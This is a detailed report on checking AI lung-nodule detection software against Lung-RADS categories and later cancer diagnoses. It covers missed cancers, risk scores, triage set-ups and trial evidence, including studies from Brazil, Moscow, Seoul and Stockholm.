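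The category of a cystic lesion depends on what the reader judges to be its main feature. A 16 mm lesion with a thick wall around an air space is a 4A if the space dominates, because v2022 then treats it as an atypical cyst. If the wall dominates, the lesion is a hollow solid nodule and a 4B. Two careful radiologists could choose differently. Software trained on ordinary nodules may not mark the lesion at all, which would be a serious miss. According to McCusker and colleagues, 22% of the cancers that readers missed in the Dutch-Belgian trial had begun beside cystic air spaces, and another 22% had begun in the airways.

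Lung-RADS v2022 changed the rules for airway nodules but left a gap. *Latest Lung-RADS Version Improves Specificity of Cancer Detection*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Boston study of 174 people with an airway nodule, 11 of whom had cancer. Version 1.1 put every such nodule in category 4A. Version 2022 moves many of them to category 2, which raised specificity in the study from 50% to 82% and left sensitivity at 91%. But it gives no category for a nodule that blocks one of the small outer branches, and a quarter of those in the study were malignant. The lead investigator, Ariadne DeSimone, recommends at least 4A for them. A validation team needs to adopt and document its own rule for these nodules, because Lung-RADS gives the software and the readers no shared category to apply.

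Suspected infection mainly affects later scans. Prokop and colleagues note that 55% of new nodules in the Dutch-Belgian trial disappeared. Suppose a man's yearly scan shows a new 9 mm solid nodule, which is category 4B by size. A radiologist who knows that he has just had pneumonia can instead choose category 0 and repeat the scan in one to three months. The American College of Radiology lists signs that favour this choice, such as more than six new nodules or a large one that has appeared quickly, but it also allows 4B if the nodule looks more like cancer. The software usually has no information about the pneumonia. Category 0 isn't on the scale from 1 to 4B, so these scans can't be included in a weighted kappa. The team should count them separately and report the software's result for each.

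A radiologist may also depart from the table on purpose. ecancer's *Cancer risk in nodules detected at follow up lung cancer screening CT* reports a study of 185 people with an earlier scan. Categories based strictly on volume performed worse than the radiologists' original categories, and applying the rules strictly moved some cancers into lower categories. When the sort turns up a category that doesn't follow from the reader's own measurements, the team should ask the reader why before correcting it. The reference needs correcting if the reader misread the table, but the scan belongs with the judgement cases if the reader saw something the table leaves out.

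## Checking the categories against cancer diagnoses

Radiologists sometimes catch a cancer by deliberately departing from the Lung-RADS table, but a comparison of categories counts this as just another disagreement. A program can also match the table on every scan and still have people with lung cancer wait a year for their next scan, because the table puts some cancers in category 2.

*Performance of Lung-RADS in different target populations* pools 31 studies that compared the categories with cancer diagnoses. Under version 1.0, 96% of people with cancer had a positive screen. Under version 1.1, which only four of the studies used, 91% of people with cancer had a positive screen and 81% of people without cancer had a negative one. The median cancer rate in those four studies was 2.4%. If 1,000 people were screened at that rate, a program that applied version 1.1 perfectly would agree completely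 with radiologists who did the same, but it would put about two of the 24 people with cancer in category 1 or 2 and flag about 185 of the 976 without cancer.

Some of these misses result from a deliberate choice. The American College of Radiology raised the category 2 size limit for ground-glass nodules to 30 mm because they tend to grow slowly and carry little risk as long as the person continues yearly scans. That limit may be too high. Radiology Business reports a study in which category 2 ground-glass nodules of 10 to 19 mm were malignant more often than smaller ones, and the investigators suggested placing those above 10 mm in category 3.

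Other cancers go unflagged because a reader overlooked them. *Incidence Lung Cancer after a Negative CT Screening* re-examined the previous scans of 113 people in the American screening trial whose cancer was diagnosed after a negative screen. Sixty of those scans showed a nodule at the site of the later cancer that was positive under Lung-RADS. Under the trial's looser criteria, 74 did, so the other 14 were presumably small nodules that fall in Lung-RADS category 2. A deep learning program detected 59 of the 60 cancers.

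### Seven cancers that the written rules moved to category 2

Mark Hammer and Suzanne Byrne, radiologists in Boston, ran the study mentioned above, in which strictly applying the rules lowered the category of some cancers. Imaging Technology News (2021) and Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Examines Use of Lung-RADS Categories on Follow-Up CT Screening* describe it. All 185 people had an earlier scan. To get enough suspicious nodules, Hammer and Byrne sampled at random within each category that radiologists had assigned in routine care: 50 nodules in category 2, 45 in 3, 47 in 4A, 30 in 4B and 13 in 4X. They then used the measurements in the same reports to categorize each nodule by the written criteria. Twenty-nine of the nodules were cancer.

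| | Radiologists' categories | Written criteria applied strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Nodules in category 2 | 50 | 83 |
| Cancers among them | 0 | 7 |
| Sensitivity, nodules seen before | 100% | 65% |
| Specificity, nodules seen before | 94% | 98% |
| Sensitivity, new nodules | 100% | 74% |
| Specificity, new nodules | 41% | 38% |

The strict criteria changed the category of 59 nodules. They moved 34 down to category 2, and seven of those were cancers. Yee, in *Stricter Lung-RADS protocol helps reclassify nodules on follow-up CT*, reports that one nodule moved out of category 2, which accounts for the total of 83. (Her headline suggests that strictness helped, although the strict criteria missed cancers that the radiologists had caught.)

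The sensitivities of 65% and 74% can't be simple counts, because strict criteria left 22 of 29 cancers above category 2, which is 76%. Hammer and Byrne probably weighted the sensitivities to correct for their enriched sampling, as they did for cancer risk. The weighted risk was 1% for stable nodules, 5% for new ones and 44% for growing ones.

Nodules moved down to category 2 because they had not changed since the earlier scan, were ground-glass and under 30 mm, or were new, solid and under 4 mm. Hammer attributes the radiologists' better result mainly to the unchanged nodules. About a quarter of the cancers grew so slowly that they looked the same after a short interval, and radiologists had kept them in a higher category because of their appearance. A 58-year-old woman had a 15 mm ground-glass nodule beside a cyst, and the nodule had grown over two years. Her radiologist reported category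 3, but the size limits put it in category 2. Surgery showed an adenocarcinoma.

The finding that radiologists put no cancers in category 2 is less certain than the finding that seven cancers were downgraded. Seeing no cancer among 50 category 2 nodules is compatible with a true rate of about 6%, and category 2 covers nearly half of all screening scans. If only 1% of those scans contained a missed cancer, that would add four or five cancers per 1,000 scans in a programme that finds perhaps 20. The radiologist's category also determines who gets a biopsy, so a cancer placed in category 2 would be diagnosed late or not at all. The study covers one hospital network and doesn't show whether a later diagnosis would have harmed the seven people. A delay of some months may well be harmless when a cancer grows slowly.

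In *Malignant Nodules Detected on Lung Cancer Screening CT*, Byrne and Hammer (2022) give more evidence of slow growth in the 76 cancers that McCusker and colleagues cite. The median time to measurable growth was 13 months by diameter and 11 months by volume. After six months, only 23% of the nodules had grown by diameter and 33% by volume. Of the 23 cancers that started in category 3, only 13% had grown by diameter at six months. A category 3 nodule that is stable at its six-month scan drops to category 2, so the rules would have falsely reassured most of these patients. The series excludes cancers that doctors biopsied or treated before a three-month scan, so slow-growing cancers are overrepresented.

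Suppose a team had used Hammer and Byrne's 185 scans to validate a program that computes the strict category from size, type and growth alone. Compared with the radiologists' categories, the program would have under-called 34 nodules as category 2. The cross-table would not distinguish the seven cancers among them from the 27 benign nodules that the strict criteria correctly downgraded. If the team had first changed the radiologists' categories to fit the strict criteria, all 34 would have counted as matches, and the results would not have shown the seven missed cancers. A validation should therefore store both categories for every nodule, and users need a way to overrule a drop to category 2 that is based only on stability.

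The slow-growth rule in the American College of Radiology's *Lung-RADS v2022* (2022) closes part of this gap, and a program with all the earlier scans can apply it. The rule doesn't help with a nodule that hasn't measurably changed, or with a ground-glass nodule like the 58-year-old woman's.

### Risk scores and nodules of the same size

Software that scores cancer risk can use features that the Lung-RADS table leaves out, such as the nodule's texture and surroundings. Researchers usually judge such scores by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen benign nodule. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

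Antonissen, Venkadesh and colleagues trained a deep learning algorithm on 16,077 nodules from the American trial. Their 2025 paper, *External Test of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Risk*, tested its score on first scans from Danish, Italian and Dutch-Belgian screening trials. The paper compared the score with the PanCan model, which combines facts about the patient, such as age and family history, with the nodule's size, type and position. These AUCs include every cancer found during screening.

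| Nodules tested | Cancers | Benign | Deep learning score | PanCan model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 180 | 7,614 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 5 to 15 mm | 129 | 2,086 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Cancers and benign nodules matched for size | 180 | 360 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

Both methods look excellent on all nodules because most benign nodules are tiny, and size alone separates them from the cancers. When the benign nodules are as large as the cancers, the PanCan model does little better than guessing, but the score ranks the cancer above the benign nodule about four times in five. Lung-RADS relies on size even more heavily than PanCan.

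Antonissen and colleagues also set each method's threshold low enough to catch every cancer diagnosed within a year. The score then rated 68.1% of benign nodules as low risk, compared with 47.4% for PanCan. These figures appear to come from the 5 to 15 mm group, which had 2,086 benign nodules. If so, and if each person had one nodule, the score would spare about 430 more people a closer look than PanCan would. However, the investigators chose the thresholds using the same scans on which they reported the results. A hospital has to fix its threshold in advance, and some cancers may then fall below it. The thresholds also only had to catch cancers diagnosed within a year, so the results reveal little about the slow cancers that Byrne and Hammer followed.

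RSNA's *Deep Learning Model Estimates Cancer Risk of Lung Nodules* describes two nodules that show how far a risk score can depart from the Lung-RADS size limits. A 71-year-old man had a 6.8 mm adenocarcinoma, which the deep learning model gave a 15.9% risk of cancer and the PanCan model gave 1.2%. A 50-year-old woman had a benign 19 mm nodule, which the deep learning model gave a 4.7% risk and PanCan gave 32.7%. If both nodules were solid, Lung-RADS would have recommended follow-up in six months for the man and immediate referral for the woman.

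Radiologists also find it hard to tell cancers from benign nodules of the same size. In *Benchmarking of AI and Radiologists for Indeterminate Lung Nodule Malignancy Risk Estimation* (June 2026), Peeters, Obreja and colleagues asked 65 radiologists to rate 300 nodules of 5 to 15 mm, 100 of them cancers, as low, intermediate or high risk. The radiologists' average AUC was 0.70, and the best program from an open competition reached 0.78. At the same specificity, the program classified 12% more of the cancers correctly.

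The design favoured the program in two ways. The organisers chose it because it had scored best on a test set that included these 300 nodules, so some of its lead may be luck. The radiologists also used a three-step rating, which produces many ties and so lowers the AUC, whereas a program can give every nodule a slightly different score. These advantages are unlikely to explain the whole gap, given the confidence intervals (0.73 to 0.84 for the program and 0.65 to 0.74 for the radiologists).

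Few studies compare a risk score directly with Lung-RADS categories. Adams, Madtes and colleagues, in *Clinical Impact and Generalizability of a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Tool* (2023), added the RevealAI-Lung similarity score to Lung-RADS for 963 people with 1,331 nodules. Several of the team worked for RevealDx, which makes the software. Diagnostic Imaging's *Emerging AI CT Tool May Provide Viable Complement to Lung-RADS Classification* gives the gains for each group:

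| Group | Gain in sensitivity | Gain in specificity |
|---|---|---|
| American trial | 68% | 17% |
| A hospital's screening programme | 25% | 33% |
| Nodules found outside screening | 117% | 18% |

These gains are relative. Sensitivity can't exceed 100%, so a gain of 117% is possible only if Lung-RADS alone caught no more than 46% of the cancers. It normally catches more than 90% when category 3 and above count as positive. The comparison must therefore have used a higher threshold, probably 4B, so the result applies to who gets a referral now rather than who gets a negative screen. The score looks useful for that decision. In the American trial group, 53 people with cancer already had high scores on a scan taken an average of 502 days before diagnosis.

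*Malignancy risk stratification for pulmonary nodules* (Piskorski, Debic and colleagues, 2025) compares Lung-RADS with Optellum's commercial score on 422 solid and part-solid nodules, 105 of them malignant, in patients at a chest hospital in Heidelberg. Lung-RADS put two of the cancers in category 2 and seven in category 3, so it missed nine if those categories count as low risk. Optellum's score, at its matching threshold, missed three. But it also flagged 142 of the 317 benign nodules, compared with 115 for Lung-RADS. The score therefore caught six more cancers and produced 27 more false alarms.

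The largest claimed advantage over Lung-RADS is for eyonis LCS, made by Median Technologies. In *Rethinking Lung Cancer Screening*, Bodard, Baudot and colleagues (2025), most of them company staff, report an AUC of 0.976 for the program and 0.885 for Lung-RADS categories that six radiologists assigned without earlier scans. With earlier scans, the figures were 0.967 and 0.893. The test scans came from the American trial, which also supplied the training scans. In an independent group of 273 people, the program's AUC was 0.945, and among the Europeans in that group, who all had chronic lung disease, it was 0.874. Given that drop, a published AUC may not hold locally.

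The 2026 review *Pulmonary nodules* points out that nearly all of this evidence is retrospective. It judges a risk score by whether the score adds information that doctors can act on beyond what Lung-RADS and the existing formulas provide.

### Nine cancers in Brazil

A hospital that checks its software against cancer diagnoses will probably get a result like the Brazilian trial's. Dos Santos and colleagues list the nine people in the trial who had lung cancer. The software put five of them in category 4B, three in 4A and one, who had a rare and usually slow-growing carcinoid tumour, in category 3. The radiologists also put all nine in category 3 or higher.

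Catching nine out of nine cancers is not conclusive, because a program that misses one cancer in ten would catch all nine 39% of the time, and one that misses one in five would do so 13% of the time. The calculation used earlier for 4B scans gives an upper limit of 28% on the miss rate.

The nine cancers were also easier to detect than cancers in general, because they came from the trial's own results and screening had already found them. Dos Santos and colleagues describe no search for later diagnoses among people with negative scans, so a cancer that both the radiologists and the software missed wouldn't be among the nine.

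The results for the other 770 people are more informative. The software flagged 263 of them and the radiologists flagged 138. If none of the 770 had cancer, specificity for cancer was 66% for the software and 82% for the radiologists. Both caught the same nine cancers, so the study detected no benefit from the software's 125 extra flags.

Even in BioMILD, a much larger trial, the software missed six of 68 people with cancer, so its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 18%.

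### Setting up the cancer check

The search for cancers should start from the diagnoses. If a hospital looks up only the people with positive scans, it will never find the cancers that its radiologists missed, so it can't count the ones that the software detected. A cancer registry covers everyone who was screened, including people who went to another hospital for treatment. In *New Classification System For Low-dose CT Screening For Lung Cancer* (2015), Paul Pinsky, who had tested Lung-RADS on the American trial's scans, called for monitoring through registries, partly to see whether the sensitivity of Lung-RADS would hold in practice.

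Someone then has to read the records. Byrne and Hammer began with billing codes and found 223 people with a code for lung cancer, a positive screen and a later scan. On review, 79 of them (35%) didn't have lung cancer. In another 28, the cancer was somewhere other than the main nodule on the positive scan. Using the codes alone would have counted all 107 as cancers caught by the screen. The protocol should therefore count a cancer as caught only if the software put the scan in category 3 or higher because of a nodule at the cancer's location.

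The number of cancers diagnosed depends on the length of follow-up. In *Lung cancer screening by nodule volume in Lung-RADS v1.1*, which covers 1,248 people from an Italian trial, 1.2% (about 15 people) had a lung cancer diagnosis within one year, 1.8% (about 22) within two and 2.6% (about 32) within three.

One year is a common follow-up window. *Transporting Lung Cancer Screening Effects From National Lung Screening Trial*, for example, counts a positive screen as false and a negative screen as true if no diagnosis follows within a year. Under that rule, if a slow-growing cancer is diagnosed after 15 months, a tool that put it in category 2 gets a true negative, while a tool that put it in 4A gets a false positive. Two years is safer because it includes the next yearly scan and the tests that follow it.

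Very long follow-up includes cancers that were not there when the scan was taken. CTSNet's *Long-Term Cancer Risk Associated With Lung Nodules* reports that people with benign-looking nodules had 1.9 times the usual risk of a lung cancer diagnosis four to eight years later, and 1.6 times the risk after eight to 11 years. Some of those cancers will have grown elsewhere in the lung, and no reader could have seen them on the first scan. A reasonable protocol is to use two years of follow-up for the main result, also report results at one and three years, and review the original images for every cancer that appears after a negative screen.

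Benign nodules need confirmation too. For the Danish scans in *Designing UNICORN* (2026), a set of shared tests for medical AI, the organisers accepted a nodule as benign only if the person had no lung cancer and at least two years of follow-up scans. Piskorski and colleagues accepted a nodule as benign after two years of stable diameter or one year of stable volume, but required a tissue diagnosis for part-solid nodules. One year is short for a nodule that looks suspicious, because half of the cancers Byrne and Hammer studied took 11 months or more to grow measurably by volume. Ground-glass nodules need even longer follow-up, since half of the 15 ground-glass cancers in that study had not grown in diameter when follow-up ended.

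Many people don't return for the scans needed to confirm that a nodule is benign. According to *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening*, only 42.6% of people in an American study kept to the recommended follow-up after a positive screen, from 30% in category 3 to 68% in 4B and 4X. If a team excludes everyone without two years of scans, it loses most of category 3. If it counts them all as benign, it mislabels the cancers among them. They belong in a third group, "unknown", which the team can check against the registry. It can then calculate the results twice, once with the remaining unknowns as benign and once with a plausible share of them as cancers.

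Slow-growing cancers are worth reporting separately, because missing three slow ground-glass cancers does less harm than missing three fast solid ones. Recording each cancer's type, its stage at diagnosis and the time from scan to diagnosis lets readers see which kind the program missed.

If a hospital only wants to know whether the software catches more cancers than its radiologists do, it needs to follow up only the scans on which they disagree. Scans that both call positive, or both call negative, can't affect the difference. In Brazil, this would have meant following up 147 people instead of 779. If four of the people flagged only by the software turn out to have cancer, and two of those flagged only by the radiologists do, the software caught two more cases. This design can't find cancers that both missed, so it can't measure the miss rate of either.

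### Why category agreement is still worth measuring

Cancer is the outcome that matters, but the category decides what happens to the patient next. Yee's *How accurate is Lung-RADS for categorizing nodules?* reports on 9,148 screening scans read in ordinary practice. The cancer rate was 3.9% in category 3 nodules, 15.5% in 4A, 36.3% in 4B and 76.8% in 4X. Most people in 4A therefore have no cancer, but a scan in three months is still the correct advice for all of them. Checking the 4A categories against cancer diagnoses would count about five in six of them as false alarms, even though they were correct. Because the cancer rate rises steadily from 3 to 4X, software that reproduces the categories well also gives information about cancer risk.

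Most programmes will also never have enough cancers to test the software usefully themselves. Of the 31 studies in *Performance of Lung-RADS in different target populations*, 24 had fewer than 59 cancers, the minimum needed to show a miss rate under 5% even if the software misses none. The median was 27. The typical cancer rate in the version 1.0 studies was 1.9%, so a hospital that screens 1,000 new people a year would find about 19 cancers. It would need about three years to collect 59 and two more to follow up the last of them, and by then the vendor would probably have replaced the software several times.

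Comparing categories takes only weeks and can reveal some faults long before they cause a missed diagnosis. For example, the sharp reconstruction kernel made Aview label solid nodules as calcified. Comparing categories on fifty scans would probably have exposed this, while a check on nine cancers might have missed it by chance.

A hospital can therefore ask the vendor for the cancer evidence and test the categories itself. The vendor should be able to say how many cancers there were, how the investigators found them, how long they followed everyone else, and which software release they tested. If the hospital is buying a newer release, the vendor can run both releases on the same cancer scans and list every scan whose category changed.

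## Testing the software for triage and in daily use

A vendor can rerun old cancer scans through a new release, but only the hospital decides whether scans that the software marks as negative are read last or not read at all. The hospital has to make that choice before it can set an acceptable error rate.

### Putting suspicious scans first

When the software only reorders the queue, a nodule it misses is only reported later. Flagging too many scans is worse, because the flagged scans then delay one another.

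Suppose the 779 Brazilian scans were a backlog and a department read 40 a day. Scans read in order of arrival would wait almost ten working days on average. If the radiologists started with the 272 scans that the software put in category 3 or above, the 136 positives among them would wait about three and a half days on average. The 11 positives that the software put in a lower category would wait about 13 days.

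Raising the cut-off to category 4 works better for a reading queue. The software put 119 scans in category 4, which the department would finish in three days. They include 50 of the 52 scans that the radiologists put in category 4, and eight of the nine cancers. Patients in category 3 aren't due back for six months, so getting a report a week sooner hardly matters.

Sorting scans helps only if a department has a backlog, not if it clears each day's scans by evening. Even a gain of eight days is small beside the three months that a person in category 4A waits for the next scan, so faster reading matters mostly for 4B. If flagged scans keep arriving, unflagged ones can be delayed indefinitely, so any scan should move to the front of the queue after a fixed wait, whatever its category.

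Dos Santos and colleagues consider it safe to put scans the software calls negative at the back of the queue, because its negative predictive value was above 97%. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the radiologists called 81% of the scans negative, so a program that flagged nothing would have had a negative predictive value of 81%.

### Setting negative scans aside

If nobody reads the scans the software marks negative, a missed positive scan is the most serious error, and a false flag only uses up reading time the hospital hoped to save. The Brazilian cross-table allows three cut-offs.

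| Software categories set aside | Scans set aside | Scans left to read | Radiologists' positives set aside | Of these, category 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 431 (55%) | 348 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 507 (65%) | 272 | 11 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 660 (85%) | 119 | 69 | 2 |

The middle row is the obvious choice because Lung-RADS uses the same cutoff. It removes 507 scans, or about 22 hours of reading at the 160 seconds per scan that Jacobs and colleagues measured on a standard viewer. The real saving would be smaller because clear scans are usually quicker to read. But ten people in category 3 would come back after twelve months instead of six, and one person in 4B would wait a year for tests. That person's later scans showed nothing abnormal, but nobody could have known that at the time. At the 3.9% cancer rate that Yee reported for category 3 nodules, the ten category 3 scans would include 0.4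 cancers on average.

A department may want to have radiologists read the scans that the software puts in category 2. The radiologists judged one in 15 of those 76 scans positive, compared with one in 72 of the 431 in category 1. Reading the category 2 scans would take a little over three more hours and would find five of the 11 positives in the two categories. Leaving category 3 scans unread too would be hard to defend, because more than a third of them were positive and one showed a carcinoid tumour.

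Lung-RADS categories allow only a few triage thresholds. A hospital that stores the software's diameters can set the threshold more precisely, which helps if the product measures nodules about 7% too small, as Aview did in HANSE. For example, the hospital could set aside only scans whose largest solid nodule measures under 5.5 mm, and check in its own data how many more scans that would leave to read.

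When radiologists read only the scans that the software flags, a cancer is caught only if both detect it, so their misses can add up in a way that separate accuracy figures don't show. In BioMILD, the software missed six of the 68 people with cancer and the radiologists missed seven. Radiologists who read only the flagged scans would have missed at least seven, and 13 if no one was missed by both. This arrangement can therefore at best match radiologists who read every scan, unless the software's marks lead them to cancers they would otherwise overlook. That is plausible, but comparing separate readings by the software and the radiologists can't show it.

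Radiologists also look for more than nodules. For one Brazilian patient, the software reported category 4B and the radiologist recorded a significant finding other than lung cancer, which turned out to be tuberculosis. If the software had dismissed the nodule and nobody had read the scan, the tuberculosis would have been missed too. British heart and chest imaging societies recommend reviewing the heart whenever it is visible on a CT scan, but a study of scans from the Dutch-Belgian trial found little benefit from looking for disease outside the lungs. A screening programme that leaves scans unread has in effect taken the second view, and should tell the people it screens that it has done so.

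### Studies of software as the first reader

Lancaster, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Outstanding negative prediction performance of solid pulmonary nodule volume AI for ultra-LDCT*, tested a prototype of Aview LCS on first scans from Moscow's screening programme, each taken with a radiation dose of no more than 1 millisievert. All 283 people had at least one solid nodule, and the task was to determine whether each person's largest nodule measured 100 mm³ or more, the European limit for a closer look. Three radiologists and a technologist agreed on a reference that put 83 people at or above the limit and 200 below it. Five chest radiologists, each with more than seven years' experience of screening scans, also measured the nodules with semi-automatic software.

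| Reader | Wrongly above the limit (of 200) | Wrongly below the limit (of 83) | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 53 | 8 | 61 |
| Radiologist 1 | 22 | 21 | 43 |
| Radiologist 2 | 25 | 11 | 36 |
| Radiologist 3 | 25 | 4 | 29 |
| Radiologist 4 | 6 | 22 | 28 |
| Radiologist 5 | 15 | 35 | 50 |

The software made the most errors overall but fewer dangerous ones than four of the five radiologists, which is the right balance for a first reader. In four of its eight misses, it measured the solid tissue correctly and labelled the nodule part-solid, so a small change to the rule would have caught them.

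At most seven of the 53 false alarms were close calls, from nodules that the software measured at 100 to 110 mm³. Lancaster and colleagues suspect that the main cause was structures attached to the nodule. They show a vein that the software identified as a nodule of 233 mm³ and a scar beside the spine that it measured at 376 mm³.

The paper's best-known figure is that software could cut radiologists' workload by 77.4% to 86.7%, and it needs some care. About half of the people in a screening programme have no nodule, so Lancaster and colleagues added 283 imaginary people without one, for a total of 566. The higher figure assumes that the software raises no false alarms at all. The lower figure subtracts the 53 that it did raise, but still assumes none among the 283 added people:

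(283 + 200 + 8 − 53) / 566 = 77.4%

The lower figure is therefore closer to a best case than a worst case. The Brazilian software flagged 10 of the 209 scans that radiologists put in category 1, about 5%. If the added people were flagged at that rate, the Moscow saving would be 75%, close to the 74.7% that Ledda and colleagues later estimated from real scans in BioMILD. If the software flagged people without nodules as often as it wrongly flagged people with small ones, the saving would be 64%.

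The study can't show what harm the eight misses would have caused, because it excluded anyone who developed lung cancer within two years. The reference wasn't fully independent, since two of its four panel members had taken part in the earlier readings and three of the five radiologists had measured with Aview's own tools. Two co-authors worked for Coreline Soft, Aview's manufacturer.

A smaller Scottish study shows how easily triage software can appear perfectly safe. AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD gains momentum for scoring of lung nodules* describes a 2018 conference poster by Mark Hall, a radiologist in Glasgow, and colleagues. Software at Radboud University in the Netherlands sorted first scans from 313 people into four groups by suspicion, and two senior radiologists graded the same scans without seeing the software's results. The poster reported that none of the 113 people in the lowest group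 had a nodule, and concluded that using the software first and having a radiologist review the suspicious scans could cut screening costs by 30%.

| | Radiologists: category 1 | Radiologists: higher category |
|---|---|---|
| Software: lowest group | 113 | 37 |
| Software: higher groups | 56 | 107 |

In the poster's cross-table, the software put 150 people in its lowest group, and the radiologists gave 37 of them a higher category. Both the software and the radiologists called the other 113 clear, so by definition none of them had a nodule. A hospital can't identify those 113 without having a radiologist read all 150 scans. Many of the 37 may have had nodules too small to change the follow-up, but the table doesn't separate them, and AuntMinnieEurope doesn't report the number of cancers.

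*The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)* ran Siemens's AI-Rad Companion on 990 first scans of Swedish women at high risk. The software missed or under-called 29 scans that the reference reading classed as positive or intermediate, so its sensitivity was 86%. It missed none of the lung cancers that doctors had treated by the end of the study. The investigators then reclassified the 29 scans under the 2025 European criteria, and all of them counted as negative. This is reassuring about those 29 people, but it doesn't raise the sensitivity to 100%. Applying the newer criteria to all 990 scans would also have changed the number of positives and false flags.

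The Stockholm investigators put the potential saving at 49%, which counts only the 489 scans that the software correctly classified as negative. The software also wrongly classified 29 scans as negative, and a hospital using it wouldn't know which ones those were, so it would set aside all 518, or 52%.

A simulation in Seoul found a much smaller saving. According to AuntMinnie's *How can AI best help in LDCT lung cancer screening?*, Meesun Lee and colleagues had five readers interpret 366 screening scans with and without LuCAS-Plus, then simulated three workflows. With the software as a pre-screener, radiologists would have skipped only 15.3% of scans, and average reading time across all scans would have fallen from 164 to 143 seconds, with no significant loss of sensitivity for category 3 and above. This workflow also had the highest specificity, 90.3%, and the lowest recall rate, 20.8%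 (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025).

Readers who used the software as an assistant on every scan found more nodules but saved almost no time. As a backup, the software proposed a higher category than the radiologist on 38.8% of scans, and rereading all of those scans raised sensitivity but took longer.

| Study | Scans | Share set aside | Positives among those set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| dos Santos and colleagues, Brazil | 779 | 65% | 11 of 147 (7%) |
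| Ledda and colleagues, Italy | 4,104 | 75% | About 50 of 465 (11%) |
| Lancaster and colleagues, Moscow | 283, all with nodules | 55% | 8 of 83 (10%) |
| Stockholm PLUS | 990 | 52% | 29 of about 207 (14%) |
| AuntMinnieEurope, Glasgow | 313 | 48% | 37 of 144 (26%), any higher category |
| AuntMinnie, Seoul simulation | 366 | 15% | No significant loss of sensitivity |

The share of scans the software sets aside as negative ranges from 15% to 75%, so a hospital can't assume that a vendor's figure will hold for its own scans. Much of the range probably comes from differences in what counts as negative. If a single mark on a 3 mm speck makes a scan positive, the software can set aside few scans.

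It also matters who reads the flagged scans. The systematic review by Geppert and colleagues includes a British study in which two radiographers with no experience of reporting chest CT used software to read 735 screening scans. They found 71% of the actionable nodules, while experienced radiologists working without software found 91%. One radiographer's follow-up decisions matched British guidelines 39.7% of the time and the other's 60.7%, compared with 71.6% for the radiologists.

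### What happened when radiologists used the software

Most hospitals that buy these programs will show the marks to radiologists, whether or not they also use the software to sort the queue. The best evidence on showing the marks is the Korean randomised trial of health checks, which Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation on Low-Dose Chest CT in Asymptomatic Individuals*. Ten chest radiologists at Seoul National University Hospital read 911 scans in routine work, 447 with Aview's marks in their usual viewer and 464 without. They reported only nodules of 4 mm or more.

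| | With software | Without software | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 3 or 4 nodule reported | 16.9% | 10.3% | 0.03 |
| Any nodule reported | 52.9% | 32.6% | 0.002 |
| Follow-up low-dose CT recommended | 15.3% | 7.4% | 0.04 |
| Reading time per scan | 187 seconds | 172 seconds | 0.23 |

For every 1,000 people, the software would lead to about 79 more recommendations for a follow-up scan. There were no cancers in about seven months of follow-up, so the trial can't show whether any of those recommendations helped. The P values are much larger than they would be for the same percentages if every scan were an independent observation, presumably because the analysis allowed for the habits of the ten radiologists. With so few radiologists, the size of the effect at another hospital is uncertain.

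Reading time was the main outcome, and the result contradicts several studies in which radiologists read test scans outside routine work.

| Setting | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve general radiologists, test scans (Geppert and colleagues) | 132 seconds | 98 seconds |
| Reader study of early cancers (AuntMinnie's *AI improves radiologists' performance for identifying lung cancer on CT*) | 133 seconds | 116 seconds |
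| Seoul simulation, software as assistant (AuntMinnie) | 164 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Seoul trial, routine work | 172 seconds | 187 seconds |

According to AuntMinnie, the trial's investigators blame the software's connection to the hospital's older viewing system and the extra scrutiny radiologists give to marks that will affect a patient's care. The additional nodules presumably also take time to check and report. A hospital that expects to save time should measure it on its own workstations.

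Geppert and colleagues found the same trade-off between detections and false alarms across the literature. In the studies they reviewed, concurrent software raised radiologists' sensitivity for malignant nodules by 3 to 15 percentage points and lowered specificity by 6 to 8 points. They then estimated the effect of using the software to screen a million people, of whom 0.5% have cancer. Based on one large Korean study, it would find 150 more cancers and send 79,600 more people without cancer for extra scans or tests, about 530 for each extra cancer. Based on an American reader study, it would find 750 more cancers and send 59,700 more people without cancer for follow-up, about 80 for each. Geppert and colleagues rated all the studies at high risk of bias and call the calculation illustrative, so its most useful result is probably the wide gap between 80 and 530. Whether the software is worth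 using depends heavily on which figure is closer to the truth, which is unknown.

The radiologists may affect the results as much as the software does. In the Korean national programme, radiologists at 14 centres used the same system, but their positive rates ranged from 7.5% to 43.3%. When Hwang and colleagues applied the Dutch-Belgian trial's volume limits instead, the rates still ranged from 11.4% to 45.0%, so the Lung-RADS limits weren't the cause of the variation. Validating the software alone would have given one result for all 14 centres.

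### What American clearance tests

The FDA's clearance of Fujifilm's Synapse Lung Nodule AI shows what evidence the US regulator asks for. Fujifilm used a 510(k) notification, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, in this case a detection program called ClearRead CT. Fujifilm tested the software on 300 screening scans. Three chest radiologists set the reference standard by majority vote. Fifteen other radiologists read every scan twice, once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart.

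The radiologists' average AUC for detecting nodules rose from 0.768 to 0.835 with the software. On a stricter measure that also requires the correct location, it rose from 0.723 to 0.800. Reading time fell by 0.76 minutes per scan. None of these results involves a Lung-RADS category, which the radiologist, not the program, assigns.

The clearance also does not cover using the program to set scans aside. Its stated use is to help a radiologist who is reading the original scan at the same time. Innolitics lists 78.3% sensitivity and 0.76 false marks per scan for the program alone, which suggests that it would also be a poor filter. If those marks fell at random, only about 47% of scans without nodules would have none.

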